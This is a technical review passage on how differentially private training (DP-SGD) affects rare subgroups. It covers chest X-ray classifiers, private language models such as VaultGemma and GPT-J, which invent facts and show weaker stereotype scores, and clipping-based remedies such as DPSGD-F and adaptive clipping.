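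### Why good features protect rare groups

Pretraining can reduce the harm in several ways. One follows from Feldman's theory, in which a private model can still get a rare example right if it can infer the label from other data. For example, if a pretrained network represents fluid around the lungs in much the same way for very young and older patients, it can learn the label from the older patients.

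Shared features also weaken the effect of clipping. In the earlier example batch, 98 majority examples and 2 minority examples affected different parameters, and clipping removed 96% of a step's benefit to the minority. If pretrained features make both groups depend on the same parameter, so that the minority gradients are (25, 0) instead of (0, 25), clipping removes only about 48% of the benefit, because the majority's gradients now help the minority too. The minority's signal rises from 2 to 51, while the noise stays at 0.8. If the network already fits the minority well, the minority's gradients may be too small to be clipped.

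A well-pretrained model also has less to learn from noisy training steps. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) found that at ε of at most 1, models pretrained on chest X-rays reached their best validation score after about 19 passes over the private data, while models pretrained on labelled photographs needed about 39.

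### Age, sex and diagnosis

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) give detailed results by patient group in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, an earlier study with the same first author. They pretrained a small network on MIMIC-CXR and then trained it privately on 153,502 X-rays from a German hospital. The table shows the network's AUC, averaged over eight findings.

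| Patients | Training images | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 7.89 | AUC at ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
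| Women | 52,843 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 6.2 |

The youngest patients were by far the smallest group but lost the least performance. Their accuracy advantage over other patients grew from 4.0 points without privacy to about 7 at ε = 0.29. The paper attributes this to young patients' X-rays being easier to read, because these patients cooperate better and have fewer other illnesses.

Difficulty also seemed to matter more than rarity among diagnoses. At ε = 7.89, the loss in AUC ranged from 1.6 points for fluid on the right side to 3.8 for congestion. The loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06), while findings that were easy to classify without privacy tended to lose less (a correlation of magnitude 0.44). With only eight findings, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. None of the findings was rare, since even the least common appeared in about 6.5% of the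 test images, which implies some 10,000 training examples, compared with 500 in the digit experiment. The paper's claim that privacy does not worsen discrimination by comorbidity is based on these results by diagnosis, not on a comparison of patients with and without several illnesses.

In the same study, disparities were larger for a model trained without pretraining on a small dataset of 975 CT scans to detect pancreatic cancer. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 points lower than for the others, compared with 0.3 points without privacy. That quarter had only 79 test patients, and results varied by several points between the three training runs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared training on the X-rays with and without pretraining, and report that pretraining seemed to help mainly the underrepresented groups.

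### Comparing starting points

The 2026 comparison isolates the effect of pretraining better, because it used the same network from five starting points. One had random parameters. Two were pretrained on ordinary photographs, one with labels (ImageNet) and one without (DINOv3). The other two were pretrained on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one with ordinary training and one with private training. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then trained each privately on five X-ray datasets and tested the models on 120,068 X-rays in total. The subgroups were the two sexes and three age bands. The table compares final training at ε of at most 1 with final training without privacy, averaged over the five datasets.

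| Starting point | Overall loss in AUC | Loss in worst subgroup | AUC of worst subgroup at ε ≤ 1 | Age gap without privacy | Age gap at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 11.4 | 49.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 17.8 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DINOv3 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| X-rays, private | 7.3 | 9.3 | 69.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| X-rays, ordinary | 5.1 | 5.9 | 78.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

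On every dataset, the worst subgroup scored highest when the model had ordinary pretraining on X-rays. Private training still widened this model's age gap by half a point. The model that started from random weights had an even narrower age gap, but only because it did little better than guessing for everyone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst subgroup's score along with the gap.

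Patients aged 70 and over were the worst-served subgroup in 20 of the 25 combinations of dataset and starting point. The average gap between the sexes was under 2 points for every starting point.

Small changes in these gaps are uncertain because each combination was trained only once. Besides having better features, the X-ray models had already learned to recognise the same five findings during pretraining. In private training they used half the learning rate of the other models, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the starting point from that of the tuning. The study did not compare patients by race because the curated lists of these datasets do not record it.

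### What pretraining leaves unprotected

The privacy guarantee for fine-tuning does not cover the pretraining data. This matters little for photographs of everyday objects, but MIMIC-CXR consists of patients' X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested making the pretraining private too, at ε = 7.93. With ε of at most 1 in the final training, private pretraining lowered average AUC by 4.9 points, from 82.1 to 77.2, and the worst subgroup's AUC by 8.5 points. Even when the final training was not private, the model with private pretraining had an age gap of 6.1 points instead of 3.9. Private pretraining therefore seems to bring back some of the unequal harm that pretraining had reduced, though the worst subgroup still fared better than with pretraining on photographs.

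The pretraining data may also lack the group that needs protection. The network would then have to learn that group's features from the private data, through clipped and noisy gradients. Researchers could test this directly by removing a group from the pretraining data but keeping it in the private data.

The closest evidence concerns hospitals. In a separate test, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets at ε of at most 1 and tested on the fifth. Pretraining on X-rays beat pretraining on ImageNet photographs on four of the five held-out datasets. On the exception, X-ray pretraining scored 66.2 and ImageNet pretraining scored 67.4. That dataset came mainly from intensive care, while the pretraining X-rays came from emergency patients. When the private training data included intensive-care X-rays, X-ray pretraining led by 83.5 to 73.2. But that hospital supplied 137,902 training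 images, and a rare group would have too few to make up for missing pretraining data in this way.

### Where the studies still disagree

The studies disagree partly because their private models did not work equally well. Suriyakumar and colleagues and the 2026 comparison both used the public collection ChestX-ray14 and networks pretrained on ImageNet. With ε of at most 1, the AUC was 49 in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study and 59 in the 2026 comparison, where pretraining on X-rays raised it to 74. The studies chose different findings, but this is still a large range for one collection of images.

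Pretraining alone does not explain such differences. On CheXpert at ε = 1, Berrada and colleagues' model, pretrained on photographs, lost under 4 points of AUC, while the ImageNet-pretrained model in the 2026 comparison lost nearly 15. The two studies used different networks, batch sizes and pretraining sets, and nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

Large disparities are less likely when a model performs well overall, but also when it fails for everybody, as in the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues. The large gaps occurred mostly between these extremes, where a model had learned the common cases but not the rare ones.

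Group size probably explains much of the rest. The largest harms appeared when a digit had 500 examples, or in rare combinations such as blond men. The medical studies mostly compared groups with thousands of images, and some of the smallest groups had the easiest cases. These studies also relied mainly on AUC, which cannot show whether using the same cutoff for every group misses more disease in one of them.

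None of this fully explains the CelebA result of Demelius and colleagues. Their tuned private model lost less than two points of overall accuracy, but the gap between groups widened in both accuracy and AUC. Berrada and colleagues had similarly small overall losses without wider gaps, and found no wider gaps in models trained from scratch either. The difference could come from the rarity of women with eyeglasses, the smaller network, the smaller batches or the task itself. Researchers could test this by repeating the well-tuned medical experiments, with and without pretraining, with one patient group reduced to a few hundred images.

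## Evidence from private language models

Unlike a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, a language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, most of them rare. Its training text also mentions many people, places and facts only once or twice. If private training harms rare cases, it should harm them in language models too, but an overall score can easily hide the harm because common words make up most of any text.

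### A next-word model trained on Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network with 10 million parameters to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. They used federated learning, in which each user trains a copy of the model on their own text and sends back only the resulting parameter changes. A server then averages the changes from 100 users per round. To make the training private, the researchers clipped each user's whole update and added noise, so the privacy guarantee covers everything a user wrote instead of a single post.

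The non-private model got 18.3% of next words right, and the private models got just over 18%. But the private models used fewer different words. They were also less accurate than the non-private model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, and about as accurate for users with larger vocabularies.

The large accuracy gain that private training seemed to give users with very small vocabularies is an artefact of how Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov prepared the data. They kept the 50,000 most frequent words and replaced everything else, including emojis and special symbols, with one placeholder. Users who posted mostly emojis therefore appeared to repeat one "word", which a model that favours very common words predicts easily.

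The paper's explanation for the harm is much the same as for the rare digit. More varied writing produces longer updates, which lose more to clipping and noise. Overall accuracy barely changes because common words account for most of the correct predictions. By this explanation, users with the largest vocabularies should also be harmed, but the experiment did not find that. Perhaps neither model had learned the rarer words that those users write.

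The harm occurred even though the formal privacy guarantee must have been very weak. The settings imply a noise multiplier of about 0.01, compared with 0.8 in the digit experiment.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger private model. Google trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, with DP-SGD from the start at ε = 2, using the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as an earlier non-private model, Gemma 2.

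The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The training program joined short documents and split long ones to make these sequences. A document could also appear in the data up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. If someone's details appear in seven sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 14, which allows including those sequences to make an outcome about a million times as likely.

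To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed up to 10% of the text to differ, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had some. The test detects only near-verbatim copying. A model can also benefit from an example it cannot reproduce, and Feldman's broader measure of memorization would count that benefit.

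Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The table compares VaultGemma's scores on four standard tests with those of a non-private model of the same size and GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
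| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 most on trivia, scoring less than a third as high. This would be expected if private training mostly keeps a model from learning specific facts, although Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training recipe.

VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, so a type of text that makes up 0.1% of the data supplies about 518 sequences per batch. With the noise multiplier of 0.61, its signal could be up to about 840 times as strong as the noise in one coordinate. In the wildlife experiment, with batches of 32, the signal from the rarest class could at most equal the noise. Very large batches therefore help subpopulations that are a small share of the data but still have many examples, though they do much less for a fact that appears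 in only one sequence.

No language model newer than VaultGemma that was pretrained with DP-SGD seems to be public. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, May 2026) described VaultGemma as the only one publicly available. It was still the only privately pretrained model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026).

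### Facts learned with and without privacy

Ramesh and colleagues asked whether private training makes language models produce more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with no pretraining data from after 2020. The fine-tuning data combined 124 Wikipedia articles about AI, mostly on products that did not exist before 2020, with 231 newly created articles about science and 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. Several of the AI articles covered overlapping subjects, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a private model could learn about a subject without relying on a single article.

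They then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. A second language model split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

| GPT-J model | AI articles | Science articles | Articles from its pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
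| Fine-tuned only on older Wikipedia articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

At ε = 8, the model scored lower on the AI articles than it had before training on them, though Ramesh and colleagues note that this small drop could be due to chance. The differences between the private and non-private models were statistically significant, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles when the comparison was by topic instead of by response.

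The second row is probably a better baseline than the first, because training on any Wikipedia articles teaches the model to write like an encyclopedia, and this alone lowered its score on the AI articles. From that baseline, the model gained 7.4 points without privacy, 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. Private training seems to have taught the model some of the new facts, but far fewer than non-private training did. It also left older knowledge intact, since the scores in the last column are all within about a point of one another.

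The private runs used batches of 4,096 and the non-private run used batches of 8, so the non-private model took several hundred times as many training steps. The comparison is realistic because private training needs large batches. But without a non-private run at the same batch size, we can't tell how much of the loss came from clipping and noise.

Five computer science graduate students also rated claims from 30 pairs of articles. Each pair had one article written by the non-private model and one by the model at ε = 16. In half of the pairs, both articles had a FactScore of at least 50%, and in the other half, both scored below 50%.

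| Articles rated | Claims rated true, no privacy | Claims rated true, ε = 16 | Claims supported by source, no privacy | Claims supported by source, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scored at least 50% | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Both scored below 50% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The students found a clear difference in support even between articles that the automatic score had put in the same half, so the score may understate the harm. The score agreed only weakly to moderately with the students' judgments of support.

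Private pretraining had a larger effect than private fine-tuning, though its privacy budget was stricter. VaultGemma scored 43.2 on the AI articles and 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's mix of training data but has twice as many parameters, scored 49.4 and 50.3. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gemma 3 1B is as small as VaultGemma. On the science articles, VaultGemma barely beat GPT-2, which scored 39.1 even though it predates those articles and its training data excluded Wikipedia.

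### Why a private model invents facts

The private models wrote only slightly less than the model trained without privacy, although a model that has not learned a fact could write less. On the AI articles, the model at ε = 8 averaged 80 words and 10.2 claims, compared with 87 words and 11.1 claims without privacy.

The likely reason is that private training teaches the form of an article better than its content. Nearly every training article begins by stating what its subject is, and many then name a maker or a date. A pattern shared by thousands of examples survives clipping and noise, but the right name or date may occur in only a few. The model learns to put a name there even when it has not learned the right one. It has to produce some next word, and nothing in this training rewarded it for indicating that it lacked the information.

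For example, the non-private model correctly described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, as a model but was wrong about its use. Both private models described it as a video game, one with two types of enemies.

Models often repeated such inventions when they wrote about the same topic several times. On the AI topics, the non-private model repeated 49 true claims for every 100 false ones, the model at ε = 16 repeated 38, and the model at ε = 8 repeated 34. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that privacy systematically shifts the model's output toward falsehoods. But the model fine-tuned only on older articles repeated 35, almost the same as the model at ε = 8, and the two were just as close on science topics (89 and 88). A simpler explanation is that the model at ε = 8 had learned how to write an article without learning most of the facts.

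Ramesh and colleagues reject the idea that the private models fall back on what GPT-J had already learned, because the models' predictions differed more from the original GPT-J's on the new articles than on familiar ones. However, learning a new style could also change predictions without adding knowledge.

Private training also spread probability over more words. Ramesh and colleagues counted the words in the smallest set of next words that together held 90% of the probability. The set was larger with private training, and larger still at ε = 8. If the probability of the right name falls from 90% to 40%, the other 60% goes mostly to wrong names.

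This flattening cannot be the whole cause of the fall in factual scores, because it also occurred on articles from the pretraining data, where those scores did not fall. On those articles, the private and non-private models mostly gave high probability to the same words. The overlap was smaller on the new articles, so private training had probably changed which words ranked highest.

A theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Ramesh and colleagues cite, connects false statements to rare facts. It states roughly that

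share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration

where miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies of facts. Facts seen once indicate how many others the data missed, much as singletons do in Feldman's theory. A well-calibrated model must leave some probability for those missing facts, and it cannot tell them from falsehoods. Miscalibration can therefore reduce false statements if it makes the model overconfident about facts it has seen.

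Noise causes a less helpful kind of miscalibration. Ramesh and colleagues simulated this with 200 training facts that each linked one of 40 people to one of 25 foods and one of 25 places, so each person appeared with about five foods at most. Their model only counted which word followed which. They added random noise to every count and set negative results to zero. About half of the pairs that had never occurred then had a positive count, and the model began to produce them. False statements became more common as the noise increased. This simple model has no gradients to clip, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect in a real language model.

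### Why perplexity missed the problem

Developers often judge private language models by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model (lower is better). Ramesh and colleagues calculated it for the articles the models had written. On many science topics, the model at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private one, even though its claims were less accurate on average. Perplexity doesn't measure accuracy, and a false claim can have lower perplexity than a true one if its wording is more generic.

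Measuring perplexity on real articles would not fully solve this, because perplexity averages over every word. Suppose 5 words in a 100-word passage carry the facts, and private training lowers the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.01. If it also raised the probability of each of the other 95 words by 23%, perplexity would stay the same. Overall accuracy hid the harm in the Reddit experiment for a similar reason.

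### How often a fact must appear

To see how repetition helps, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 facts about fictional places, such as the capital of Zephyria. They made 15 passes over the data, and each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives two thresholds, 7 and 30 appearances. A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 appearances per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at lower values of ε. Pretraining therefore made new facts easier to learn, even though the facts were fictional.

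Ramesh and colleagues infer that models fine-tuned with meaningful privacy will probably fail to learn most facts in practice. The experiment is too small to support this. Judging by the numbers of facts and repetitions, the dataset had only about 580 examples, so each of the most repeated facts made up about a tenth of it. If the model could not learn even those, noise had probably disrupted the whole training run rather than specifically harming rare facts.

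The definition of differential privacy also does not forbid learning such facts. Sixty copies count as sixty separate examples, so at ε = 13 the guarantee sets no useful limit on what the model may learn from them together. A larger dataset with larger batches would allow far less noise relative to the signal at the same ε. The thresholds therefore reflect how DP-SGD performs on very little data more than how often a fact must appear in a large corpus for a model to learn it.

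### Stereotypes

Losing rare associations could make a language model more prejudiced if it loses the counterexamples to a stereotype, or less prejudiced if it fails to learn the stereotype. Tenorio and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two non-private models on tests that measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an alternative. A score of 50 means no preference.

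| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, word in a sentence | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias, depends on ideas about occupations | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

VaultGemma had the lowest score on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that privacy weakened the associations between groups and stereotypes. That fits the WinoBias results, where the difference was large on sentences that depend on such associations and absent on sentences that grammar alone can resolve.

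But VaultGemma is a weaker model overall, and a model that has learned less would also score closer to 50. Tenorio and colleagues checked that it could still distinguish meaningful sentences from unrelated ones, which it did almost as often as the other models. That is a much easier task than identifying which occupations people associate with women. Comparing VaultGemma with an equally weak non-private model would help separate the two explanations.

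The advantage did not carry over reliably to other tasks. When the models completed sentences about different groups, VaultGemma had the smallest gap in how respectfully it described them in three of four comparisons, but never the smallest gap in positive or negative tone. On questions about people from different groups, VaultGemma's accuracy was between 31% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The models were also mostly close to chance on tables of personal data, so these last two tests provide little evidence about bias.

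Earlier work on private fine-tuning found the opposite effect. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 82-million-parameter model DistilGPT2 on Wikipedia text. The table shows how often the model preferred stereotypes about race and religion, and how much more toxic its text was after prompts about women than after prompts about men.

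| DistilGPT2 model | Stereotype preferred (%) | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2 | 0.018 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 57.3 | 0.016 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 20 | 58.2 | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 10 | 58.4 | 0.079 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 3 | 60.1 | 0.052 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's preference for stereotypes by about three points. Privacy prevented most of that improvement at ε = 3, but private fine-tuning did not make the preference stronger than it was before training. The toxicity gap is more worrying because it grew well beyond its starting value. But it was largest at the loosest privacy budget, which is hard to explain if privacy itself is the cause. All the runs also used the same learning rate and a batch size of 16, which are poor settings for private training.

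Srivastava and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping. Text with many female words had longer gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the difference. They argue that non-stereotypical associations are less common, so clipping removes more of the signal from those associations. But they compared the gradients of text with female and male words, not of stereotypical and non-stereotypical text, so the measurements support only part of this argument.

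The fine-tuning and pretraining results may be compatible. DistilGPT2 had already learned stereotypes before its private training began, so privacy mainly limited what it could learn from counterexamples. VaultGemma had to learn the stereotypes through clipped and noisy gradients. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing private pretraining and private fine-tuning on the same model and text.

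### Groups of writers and speakers

Results for classifiers built on pretrained language models are also mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that private fine-tuning can make it harder for a model to separate positive from negative examples across protected groups and the rest of the population. The effect depended on both the dataset and the privacy budget.

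*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* found fairly small changes on text at looser privacy budgets. It also includes a speech task in which a model without pretraining used recordings of chief executives to predict how much their companies' share prices would fluctuate. Women made up 12% of the speakers. At ε of about 1, the difference in error between groups nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.57, while overall error rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

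The same study also trained models to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst. With this method, strict privacy narrowed the gap between groups on four of five datasets. On the celebrity photographs, the gap fell from 51 points to 6, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. The study attributes the narrowing to noise acting as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely and is known to help this method. On blog posts, however, the gap barely changed, and on American reviews it narrowed mainly because the model performed much worse overall, with its score falling from 90 to 34.

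### Rare facts, rare languages and social groups

These experiments measure different kinds of rarity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes rare languages and dialects, underrepresented cultures, specialist subjects, and very recent or poorly documented events. Ordinary models already do badly on all of them. In one test the paper cites, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

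Isolated facts are probably the most vulnerable, because a model usually cannot work out a product's maker or a town's founder from other text. Languages and dialects have much more in common with one another. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) shows that privacy is compatible with fair performance across languages and with representations that many languages share, but conflicts with making each prediction traceable to a few training examples. If a model learns a rare language partly through its similarities to common ones, no single example has to matter much. This shows that fair private models are possible, but it does not show that DP-SGD will produce them.

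Social groups are not necessarily rare. Women, for example, appear often in Wikipedia text, though a particular statement about them may be rare. Stereotype tests measure how a model describes a group, while the Reddit experiment and the studies of reviews measure how well a model serves the people who write, so a private model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

The evidence comes from very few models. Both studies of private pretraining tested VaultGemma, so a peculiarity of its training could affect both sets of results. The main fine-tuning results on generated text come from GPT-J and DistilGPT2, which are small and old by current standards. None of these models was later trained to follow instructions or admit uncertainty. Such training might reduce invented facts without teaching the model the missing ones, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test it.

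## What attempted remedies show about the cause

If changing one part of private training narrows the gap between groups, that part was contributing to the gap. Researchers have proposed several corrected versions of DP-SGD, most of which change how it clips gradients. These versions are imperfect tests of the cause, because changing the clipping usually also changes the noise or the size of the training steps.

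### A separate clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues gave every group its own clipping bound. At each step, their algorithm, DPSGD-F, counts how many of a group's gradients are longer than a base bound C₀, and adds noise to the counts to keep them private. Group k then gets the bound

Cₖ = C₀ × (1 + share of the group's gradients above C₀ ÷ share of all gradients above C₀)

A group with no gradients above C₀ keeps the bound C₀, while a group with an average share of them gets 2C₀. The noise is proportional to the largest bound, so the privacy guarantee still covers everyone. The table shows the results at ε = 6.55 on a digit dataset with only 500 images of the digit 8.

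| Training | Privacy cost for 2s (points) | Privacy cost for 8s (points) | Privacy cost for all digits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, bound 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, bound 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| DP-SGD, bound 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| DPSGD-F | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The highest bound that DPSGD-F gave any digit was close to 3, so it added about as much noise as ordinary DP-SGD with a bound of 3. Yet accuracy on the 8s fell by 4.3 points with DPSGD-F, compared with 20.1 with ordinary DP-SGD. Since the main difference is that DPSGD-F clipped the other digits harder than the 8s, the smaller loss is good evidence that uneven clipping causes much of the harm.

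DPSGD-F changes the balance between the groups in each step. It does not make the rare group's signal any clearer, because the noise rises with the clipping bound. In the earlier batch of 98 majority and 2 minority examples, the minority's signal was 2.5 times the noise at every bound. DPSGD-F lowers overall accuracy by only about half a point compared with a uniform bound of 5. A developer who tuned only for overall accuracy would therefore choose the uniform bound, at which the 8s lose 11 points.

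The reweighting in the table multiplies each clipped gradient by a number inversely proportional to the size of its group, about 11 for an 8. It made the losses equal, but the 2s lost twice as much as under DP-SGD with the same base bound. It changed neither group's loss on the Adult income data, and it overcorrected on the Dutch census with fewer women, where men lost 14.2 points and women gained 2.5. DPSGD-F, which responds to gradient length instead of group size, brought the two losses within two points of each other on both datasets. Group size alone therefore cannot explain the harm. Some of the improvement on the census data may reflect better training, since DPSGD-F roughly doubles the average bound, which lengthens the steps. Xu and colleagues did not try higher uniform bounds on those data.

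Other teams got weaker results from DPSGD-F. Esipova and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the rare 8s from 26% to 59% at ε = 5.9, compared with 84% without privacy. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) reports that at ε = 1 its accuracy on the worst digit was only 5.5%, below the 20.4% of ordinary DP-SGD. It did much better at higher ε. The noise in the counts may be the reason. In the original experiment, the noise added to each count had a standard deviation of 8, although a batch contained only about two 8s, and stricter privacy requires more noise.

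### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues tried to stop clipping from turning the training step away from the direction that would help a group. Their algorithm, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, multiplies gradients of length Z or less by the same factor, C₀/Z, and shortens longer ones to length C₀. The threshold Z is meant to exceed almost all gradient lengths. After each step, the algorithm raises or lowers Z based on a noisy count of the very long gradients.

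In the example batch, with Z = 25 and C₀ = 1, the sum becomes (1.96, 2), which has the same direction as without clipping. With noise of 0.8, each group's signal is about 2.5 times the noise. An ordinary clipping bound of 25 gives the same ratios, because clipping at Z and then multiplying by C₀/Z is the same calculation as DP-SGD with a bound of Z and a lower learning rate. The remedy therefore amounts to a high, moving clipping bound with small steps, and its drawback is the extra noise that a high bound requires.

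The table shows the privacy costs on digits at ε = 5.9 and on CelebA at ε = 2.49, where the task was to classify faces as male or female. DPSGD-Global is an earlier version that keeps Z fixed and discards gradients larger than Z.

| Training | 2s | Rare 8s | Faces without eyeglasses | Faces with eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 8.9 | 57.9 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| DPSGD-F | 8.5 | 24.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
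| DPSGD-Global | 7.4 | 22.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 6.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Every group gained, and the gap between the digits fell from 49 points to 13. Step-by-step measurements on Adult showed that scaling almost eliminated errors in direction but increased errors in length. The gap narrowed anyway, which supports the view that direction matters more. But the 8s still lost three times as many points as the 2s, so noise and short steps probably cause some of the harm.

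The comparison favors the remedy because the DP-SGD baseline used a clipping bound of 1 for both sets of images, and raising the bound equally for both can by itself greatly reduce the loss on rare 8s.

Demelius and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over their full range of settings. DPSGD-Global-Adapt did better than DP-SGD in most settings on Adult, CelebA and the employment data. On COMPAS it mostly made no difference, and on digits it sometimes widened the gap. When they tuned both algorithms for overall accuracy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets, CelebA and the digits. They conclude that the algorithm is not a robust solution.

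However, tuned DP-SGD had left a large extra gap only on those two datasets, so the remedy had little to correct on the other four. The retest is therefore more favourable to the remedy than a count of two out of six suggests.

### When the clipping bound follows the majority

Choosing a clipping bound is laborious, so some versions of DP-SGD adjust it during training. After each step they update it to

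C × exp(η × (b − γ))

where b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than τC, γ is the target for that share, τ sets the threshold and η sets the speed of adjustment. Linzh Zhao and colleagues found that this can harm the groups that most need help, as they report in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*.

The paper's simplest example adds no noise and provides no privacy. A program estimates the mean of a set of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1, so the right answer is about 0.4. The gradient for each number is its distance from the current estimate, τ is 1 and the target share is half. Once the estimate gets close to 0, only the 40% near 1 have gradients above the bound. That is under half, so the bound keeps shrinking. Once the bound is tiny, every number has the same influence whatever its distance, and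 the estimate settles near 0, close to the median. Clipping alone is therefore enough to pull the estimate away from the mean and toward the majority's value.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to set a minimum for the bound. They tested it on a set of digit images with about 600 examples of the digit 8, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images whose classes are equal in size but sometimes look alike (shirts, pullovers and coats). The table shows a small network's accuracy on the worst class, averaged over ten runs.

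| Data and privacy budget | Constant bound | Adaptive bound, no floor | Adaptive bound with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| Digits, ε = 2 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| Digits, ε = 4 | 72.4 | 64.3 | 78.9 |
| Clothing, ε = 1 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 48.9 |
| Clothing, ε = 2 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 59.4 |
| Clothing, ε = 4 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 54.6 |

Without a floor on the clipping bound, accuracy on the worst digit fell from 71.5% to 64.3% when the privacy budget rose from 2 to 4. A larger budget means less noise, which should have raised accuracy, so clipping probably caused the drop. In the clothing results, the problem also affected classes that are hard to tell apart but not rare. However, the tests didn't include a model trained without privacy, so we can't tell how much of the low accuracy on these classes comes from privacy. On the two census datasets, the floor made no significant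 difference to accuracy for men or women compared with a constant bound.

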